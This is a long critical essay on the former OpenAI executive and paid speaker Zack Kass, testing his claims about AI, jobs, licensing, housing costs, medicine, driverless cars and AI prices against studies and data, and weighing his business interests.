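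Scarce labor alone didn't guarantee gains for workers in the fourteenth century either. English landowners tried to cap wages by law in 1351, and in much of eastern Europe lords eventually bound peasants more tightly to the land. Acemoglu and James Robinson used this contrast in *Why Nations Fail* (2012) to argue that political institutions decided who gained from the plague. Kass's account includes the towns of western Europe but leaves out the eastern serfs.

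### "Illegal automation"

Kass thinks today's institutions mostly protect the wrong people. He says he has written a paper that documents 1.5 million jobs in America and 7 million in Europe that are illegal to automate. His favourite example is the eye test. He blames the price of eye tests and contact lenses on a "cartel" of ophthalmologists who have lobbied for rules that keep machines out. He also mentions rules that require union members to carry goods into event venues, and hospitals that staff an operating room with nine people partly to bill for them. He expects lawyers to write whatever laws they need to protect their own jobs. He thinks software engineers could be among the first to lose theirs, because they got rich too quickly to form a union.

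Legal restrictions on who may do certain work explain a good deal about which jobs survive. An essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes a federal court ruling that upheld North Carolina's restriction on drone operators, whose maps and models counted as illegal surveying. Some of these rules also protect the public, which Kass rarely mentions. For example, an eye exam for lenses can also catch glaucoma.

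The size of the problem depends heavily on what one counts. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so Kass's 1.5 million is less than 1% of them, too few to explain much about the future of work. AEI estimates that about a fifth of all jobs require formal certification, but a licensed accountant can still use AI to do the work of three. The investor Marc Andreessen makes the broadest claim in *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment*, that AI is already illegal in most of the economy.

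These protections are also central to what Kass calls the distribution problem. In the McKinsey interview he describes three possible futures. Society could automate a great deal, get rich and then have to share the gains, or it could automate very little and stagnate. In the third, which he finds "tricky", some jobs go and politicians save others. People who have lost their work will ask why their neighbours have not, and he expects the next 20 years to be the hardest. This is a real source of resentment, but it is resentment between workers. Kass gives much less attention to the division between workers and the people who own the machines.

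Kass does address who receives the gains in his worst case. He told Jorgenson that there was roughly a 10% chance of civil unrest, even "class war", by about 2050. He attributes this to identity displacement, but then describes an economic grievance, that power and wealth "concentrate so much so fast". A 10% chance of class war is high for something he otherwise treats as a red herring.

### Jobs so far

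Kass was relaxed about employment when he spoke to Young and Profiting in 2026. He expected most labour figures to look good and thought even customer service jobs were "still actually net growing", though he gave no figures. He suspects companies that blame AI for layoffs are often covering for overhiring during the pandemic. His main example is Block, the payments company, though he admits he hasn't looked at its filings.

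The best-known evidence on young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. They controlled for shocks that affected a whole firm. By July 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same jobs held steady or grew. Total employment can therefore grow, as Kass says it has, while people at the start of their careers find fewer openings.

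Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no such effect in Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations about their chatbot use and matched the answers to official records of pay and hours. They ruled out average effects larger than 1% two years after ChatGPT's release. Both results can be right, because an average over all workers can hide a fall in entry-level hiring, and results from Denmark may not hold in the United States. Both studies also predate much of the improvement in AI agents, so a null result from 2024 is weak evidence about 2027.

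When Kass discusses young workers, he focuses mainly on what they will learn. He told McKinsey that automating the "grunt work" of junior lawyers and consultants will produce managers who don't understand the work below them. If the American payroll figures are a guide, young workers are having trouble getting hired in the first place.

Pessimistic forecasts can be even weaker. *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers*, a 2025 report by the Senate HELP Committee's minority staff, warns that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. The staff got that number by asking ChatGPT to assess job descriptions.

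### Cheap televisions and expensive houses

Kass responds to people who feel poor by arguing that technology has already made goods cheaper. He says a television that once cost $10,000 now costs $100, while housing, healthcare and education have become 280% more expensive over 30 years. He doesn't say whether he adjusted for inflation, and American prices in general roughly doubled over that time. Still, these are the costs people complain about, and he is right that cheaper televisions don't make up for them.

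He blames housing costs on politicians who stopped people building. His figures for new American homes are badly off, as the Census Bureau's count of housing starts shows:

| Decade | Kass's figure | Housing starts, Census Bureau |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 18 million | about 15 million |
| 1990s | 17 million | about 14 million |
| 2000s | 6 million | about 15 million |
| 2010s | none given | about 10 million |

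Homebuilding peaked in 2005, fell after the housing bubble burst and stayed low through the following decade. Kass says it collapsed in the 2000s because Nancy Pelosi and Chuck Schumer "took power", but Pelosi first became Speaker of the House in 2007, and cities and counties write most of the rules on what people may build. Although his numbers are wrong, many economists agree with him that restrictive zoning makes housing expensive.

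Policy only partly explains high prices. The economist William Baumol pointed out in the 1960s that services which depend on human time become relatively more expensive as the rest of the economy becomes more efficient, because schools and hospitals have to match the wages other employers can pay. AI could help if it saves teachers and doctors time, but it can do less about the scarcity of land. If AI makes some people much richer, they will bid up the price of houses near the beach in Santa Barbara, even if robots can build them cheaply.

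Kass is inconsistent about how much technology can do. In SuperDataScience's *Unmetered Intelligence Is Heralding the Next Renaissance, with Zack Kass* he called for using it to "drive down the cost of everything", including housing, healthcare and education. On Young and Profiting he said that, apart from new drugs, it was "pretty hard to think of a technology" that would change the course of living costs, given the political restrictions. He even imagined AI improving very quickly without it mattering. The two statements can be reconciled if technology could make these things cheap but political restrictions prevent it. But then abundance depends on voters and legislators changing their minds, which cheap machine intelligence doesn't make them do.

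Kass told Jorgenson that his housing policy includes more building permits, higher height limits, fewer compulsory parking spaces and a tax on second homes, and that he plans to run for mayor of Santa Barbara in five years. He acknowledges that these changes would make some people poorer, since "a lot of our parents' homes have to get less valuable". He calls the permits and the tax "dead on arrival" in Congress. He says a tax on non-residents worked in Vancouver, but the city is still one of the most expensive in North America.

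Cheaper housing would help a displaced worker, but it wouldn't replace a wage. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI who also predicts abundance, has been more direct about this than Kass. Fortune (2026) reports that he warns of a "severe redistribution problem" and proposes a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Kass cites the economist Nouriel Roubini's forecast that in 2060 unemployment will be 80% and the economy will be growing 20% a year, and says that it "makes economic sense". At that rate output would double about every four years, while four in five people who wanted work would have no wage. Kass's only explanation of how they would get a share is that value would be "sort of flowing all these different places".

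Kass has met people who did not share in the gains. A man from Abilene, Texas, came up to him after a talk to ask why OpenAI was building a data centre there. The man said it had hired nobody from the town and paid the town no tax, and that electricity had gone up 30%. Kass agreed that this was "messed up", called it a policy issue and told him to call his congressman.

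## Hype, forecasts and paid speaking

The man from Abilene took his complaint to Kass because, as Kass told Jorgenson, he is the closest many people will get to an OpenAI executive. Kass is now a former executive who earns his living by giving talks about AI and helping companies use it. That makes it easy to accuse him of hype, which questions both his motives and his accuracy, but being paid to be hopeful does not make someone wrong.

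### His business interests

An older listing by the agency Speakers Inc gives Kass's fee as $20,000 for a virtual talk and $35,000 for one out of town. His fees have since roughly doubled. In late November 2026, Premiere Speakers Bureau listed him at $60,000 to $75,000 for a live keynote. Leading Authorities quoted similar fees for the United States in July, and $75,000 or more for Europe and Asia. Key Speakers listed slightly lower fees in August, at $30,000 for a virtual talk and $65,000 for one in person. Premiere takes its commission out of the speaker's fee, so Kass doesn't keep the full amount.

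In *Zack Kass’ Book The Next RenAIssance Is Officially Out Today* (2026), BigSpeak said Kass had visited more than 250 boardrooms and spoken to roughly 300,000 people in the previous three years. Clayco, a construction company that has him on its board of advisers, says he visited more than 500 boardrooms in five years. Both counts could be right, but the five years include part of his time at OpenAI, so some of those visits were presumably sales meetings.

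Gartner's biography of Kass lists Coca-Cola, Morgan Stanley and the drug company Amgen as clients. Coca-Cola's president, John Murphy, says in a testimonial on the Speaker Agency site that Kass "helped us plan our entire AI strategy". Kass also chairs the AI advisory council of Ruder Finn, a public relations firm. He and Roy Singh, formerly chief AI officer at the consultancy Bain, founded Korza, which sells AI services to mid-sized companies, many of them family-owned. Kass described Korza in Modern CTO's *What Will Usher in the Next Renaissance with Zack Kass* as a version of the data-analysis company Palantir for that market. He didn't tell Jorgenson, Modern CTO or Young and Profiting whether he still holds any OpenAI equity, which early employees usually received as part of their pay.

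### What the money shows

These interests are a good reason to check what Kass says, but they don't show that he is insincere. He wrote that his "optimism remains unshaken" in his 2023 essay on leaving OpenAI, before he had a speaking career to protect.

Paid speaking can bias a sincere person too. Premiere advertises that one of Kass's talks will leave an audience with "renewed optimism", and an organiser who wants that is unlikely to book someone who leaves the room worried. Kass told Jorgenson that he had worked hard on his storytelling and that people had long been eager to hear his message. He also agreed that learning which ideas resonate on stage has "incredible outsized value" for a book. But applause measures how much people like an idea, so after a few hundred talks, a speaker who believes every word could still end up with the ideas audiences enjoy most. That might be why misaligned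 superintelligence is in his book but not in his 2026 slides, although he may just think it too unlikely to mention.

His defence of data centres is a clearer example of why the checking matters. Kass didn't mention his role at Clayco, which builds data centres, when he told Young and Profiting that people who worry about the environment should start with something else. He said that about 67% of California's water goes to almonds, while data centres rank eleventh among the state's water users. Farming does use far more water than computing, but common estimates for almonds are nearer 10 to 15%. He also said data centres take 3% of the country's energy. If he meant electricity, that was already too low, because Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated 4.4% for 2023 and expected between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. The errors may be innocent, but both favour an industry he works for.

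Kass's attacks on technology companies count against the charge that he is a mouthpiece for the industry. He says Mark Zuckerberg "might be a public enemy" and that, after hearing Zuckerberg and the head of Instagram deny that children were addicted to the app, he decided both could be tried in The Hague. He has also accused OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting a cartel.

But it's hard to see how they hurt his business. Coca-Cola has little reason to care whether he admires Instagram, and companies that buy AI gain if its makers have to compete on price. Korza's pitch includes a warning about suppliers. Kass told Modern CTO that law firms are paying for software from a company that will probably become a rival law firm. A better test of his independence would be whether he tells the executives who hire him that they need less AI than they think. His business would suffer much more if clients decided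 that AI didn't matter very much than if they believed it was dangerous, since frightened companies hire advisers too.

None of this would justify dismissing Kass's claims unread. He could still be right about medicine while being paid $75,000 a talk. He makes the same mistake himself when he dismisses other people for reasons unrelated to whether they are right about misalignment. He told Young and Profiting that technologists, "especially the AI safety folks", are poorly placed to discuss the meaning of life, and that he always jokes that he doesn't care what people with bad personal hygiene think about the future of humanity.

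### The case that AI is overhyped

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that "AI" is a marketing term for very different kinds of software. They say language models produce likely sequences of words, and people mistake the fluent result for understanding. They think hype about AI does practical harm because it helps employers devalue work and helps governments replace teachers or doctors with something worse. They also regard predictions of doom as hype, since those too make the product sound immensely powerful.

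Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make a more moderate argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, but its effects to take decades, because a new method has to become a useful product and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around them, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Both works are about the industry in general and came out before Kass's book.

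Progress in 2026 has greatly weakened the doubts about AI's capability. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. A computer checked every step in the proof-checking language Lean, and the Lean community certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Bender and Hanna's account gives little reason to expect such a proof, whatever one means by "understanding". Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting events such as elections. That prediction is only just holding. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson reported a statistical tie between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots on a broad set of questions.

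Kass did better when he spoke about unreleased models. Hello Partner reported that in September 2024 he told a marketing conference that GPT-4 was nothing compared with what was in the lab. That same month, OpenAI released the first of its models trained to reason at length.

The skeptics' other arguments don't depend on what a model can do. A model that proves theorems may still be a poor substitute for a teacher, and a hospital may take ten years to use it well.

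### Checking his claims

Kass told Jorgenson that he wished society would reward people who "aren't even right" but are willing to be "directionally accurate" about the distant future. That standard may inspire people, but it makes his forecasts hard to check.

| Kass's claim | Made | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Every child in poorer countries will have an AI teacher | 2024 | Unmet, with no deadline |
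| Alpha School's model will reach a public school within two years | 2026 | Too vague to judge |
| A major disease cure will come within five years, well before driverless cars are widespread | 2026 | Too vague to judge |
| The age of autonomous agents will begin in earnest in late 2026 | 2026 | Borne out in software, unmet in daily life |
| Driverless cars are far safer than most human drivers | 2026 | Largely borne out on city streets |
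| Intelligence will become as cheap and available as a utility | Since 2021 | Borne out on price, unmet on "unmetered" |

**Schools.** There was little evidence for AI teachers when Al-Sibai mocked them in 2024, but there is some now. Martín De Simone and colleagues tested an after-school programme in Nigeria for the World Bank, in which students used a chatbot for six weeks (*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, 2025). These students scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't taken part, on a test of English, digital skills and AI. That is a large gain for six weeks, but teachers guided the sessions in person. The International Telecommunication Union also estimates that about 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025.

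Kass's favourite school is Alpha, a private company in Austin where children spend two hours a day with tutoring software. He says this is having "exceptional benefit". Alpha reports very high test scores, but it compares its pupils with national averages, and tuition in Austin is about $40,000 a year. The comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the software rather than to the kind of family that can afford the school or the adults who supervise the children. In December 2024, well before Kass made his bet on a public school, Arizona approved an online charter school using the same model. Charter schools are publicly funded, so if the bet is read literally, he had almost won it when he made it. If he meant ordinary local schools, and the "massive rebound" in literacy that he expects to follow, he has until 2028.

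Kass told Jorgenson to expect "some incredible cure for some incredible disease" by about 2031. He told Modern CTO that a cure for cancer would come before roads full of driverless vehicles, adding that multiple cancers could be cured without curing all of them. Doctors already cure most testicular cancers and most childhood leukaemia, so nobody can check the forecast until he names the disease.

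Kass's examples of progress so far are easier to check than his forecasts, and he overstates all of them. He said on the podcast Young and Profiting that AI had recently found the first antibiotic in 60 years. Researchers have used AI to find promising new compounds that worked in mice, but entirely new classes of antibiotic reached patients in 2000 and 2003 without it. He credited AI with cutting HIV out of DNA, but scientists did that in cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He also described an American baby cured by a single shot of custom gene therapy, "thanks to CRISPR and AI". The treatment was a remarkable achievement, mostly of gene editing, but the baby, KJ Muldoon, had three doses in 2025, and his doctors were careful not to call it a cure.

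Kass was bolder with a radiologist who cited a paper at a medical conference and told "you tech bros" to stop lying. Kass says he replied that the paper was very old and that computer vision had now solved every kind of scan except the chest scan. American regulators had by then cleared hundreds of AI products for radiology, but most of them look for only one or a few findings, such as a bleed in the brain, which is far short of solving nearly every scan. Chest X-rays are also among the most studied uses of AI in radiology.

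Kass expects cures to arrive before driverless cars because a drug doesn't need new roads. The argument is reasonable, but he gets the timing wrong. He thinks Covid proved that a drug can reach the market in six months. Pfizer's vaccine received emergency approval about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, even with governments treating it as the most urgent project in the world. Researchers can also count infections in a vaccine trial within months, but they need years to learn whether a cancer has come back.

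**Agents.** In the spring of 2026 Kass said agents were in their "teen sex phase", meaning that everyone was talking about it and it wasn't clear who was doing it. He expected real use to begin later in the year. It has begun for programmers. In July Jarred Sumner described moving a program of about 535,000 lines into another language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude (*Rewriting Bun in Rust*). The independent evaluator METR reported in November that public models now complete, half the time, some tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Kass's own test is whether an agent can reliably fetch his bank statement and send it to his accountant. Once one can, he says, he will never visit the bank's website again. He also expects most people to stop browsing most websites, which hasn't happened.

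**Driverless cars.** Kass says Waymo's cars are "multiple standard deviations safer" than most drivers. Waymo doesn't measure safety in standard deviations, but it found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

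There is much less evidence on deaths. Americans die at a rate of about 1.2 for every 100 million miles driven, so 270 million miles of ordinary driving would produce about three deaths, too few to tell whether a lower count reflects safer driving or luck. Kass ignores this when he says the cars are clearly going to save 7,000 children a year. His number is also too high. About 1,100 children under 15 died on American roads in 2022, and including all teenagers raises the total to only about 4,000.

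In November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after several cars drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then paused freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Evidence from city streets therefore doesn't establish how the cars behave elsewhere. The episode also counts against Kass's claim that people have no tolerance for machine failure and that one swerving Waymo brings an international outcry to shut the whole thing down. The state's ban covered only freeways, where the cars had failed, and Waymo kept giving more than half a million rides a week in cities.

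Kass's best forecast is about AI prices. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750th as much.

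Intelligence is getting cheaper, but it is still metered. OpenAI reported in November that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. As the price of each task falls, people give AI more and harder tasks, so the total bill can rise. Kass compares intelligence to water and electricity, but most households still pay for both by the meter, even though Lewis Strauss, who ran the US Atomic Energy Commission, promised in 1954 that electricity would be "too cheap to meter".

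### Where he agrees with the skeptics

Kass is more skeptical than his talk titles suggest, especially about how quickly people will use AI. In 2023 he told the McIntire School of Commerce that he knew how the world adopts AI "better than most people", the subject on which his career gives him some authority. He told Jorgenson he expected most day-to-day work to stay roughly the same for five years. He told Modern CTO that ChatGPT and Claude spread so fast because they were cheap, not because the technology was amazing. He also thinks his friends in technology grossly overestimate the demand for robots at home, and puts the broad benefits of physical AI 10 to 15 years away. He planned to cover robotics and manufacturing in his book but cut the material when he realised it contradicted his chapter on societal thresholds.

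On Young and Profiting, Kass described a paper he was about to publish, *The Diminishing Model Returns Theory*. It argues that at some point the next great model won't matter to anyone, because society will still be adjusting to the last one or the one before. He said it was "quite possible" that in two years there would be excellent fake videos of celebrities and still no great drug discoveries, though he didn't expect it. He also liked an argument that sending someone careless AI-generated work is like smashing a plate in their home and walking out.

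Much of this is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but Kass mostly treats slow adoption as a political failure, while they think caution is often sensible where errors can kill. Slow adoption also makes his promise of abundance less certain, since he can't consistently claim both that cheap intelligence will soon transform ordinary life and that society won't be able to absorb it.

People who fear catastrophe fault Kass for underestimating what AI will be able to do, while hype skeptics would fault him for overestimating it. These objections conflict less than they seem to, because slow adoption holds back benefits more than it holds back harm. A hospital needs approval, training and insurance before it can use a diagnostic system, but someone who wants to break into the hospital's computers needs none of these. Kass could have reached this point from his own two thresholds, since only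 the technological one limits a criminal. AI could therefore become dangerous before ordinary people see much of the abundance.

### "A credible realist"

When Hala Taha, the host of Young and Profiting, asked Kass whether he was an AI optimist, he said he had stopped using the term and now calls himself an AI adviser and "a very accomplished and credible realist". The new label makes him harder to argue with because, unlike "optimist", it implies that he has no bias. But later in the same interview he said he was "very optimistic" about people's ability to reconnect with what makes them happy, and "lead with optimism" is one of the four principles in his book.

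Kass has better answers than the new label. The book puts the costs before the promise, which most promoters don't do. He has also called imagining a better world a moral obligation. This has some merit, because people rarely build what nobody has imagined. But an obligation to imagine a good future isn't a reason to think it likely, and Kass often moves from imagining one to predicting one without saying so.

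Kass, who described himself to Modern CTO as a spokesperson for the industry, also thinks people distrust AI partly because the industry has explained itself badly. This is probably true of many people who have never used AI for anything important. But the man from Abilene seems to have understood the data centre well, and he complained about jobs, taxes and the price of electricity.
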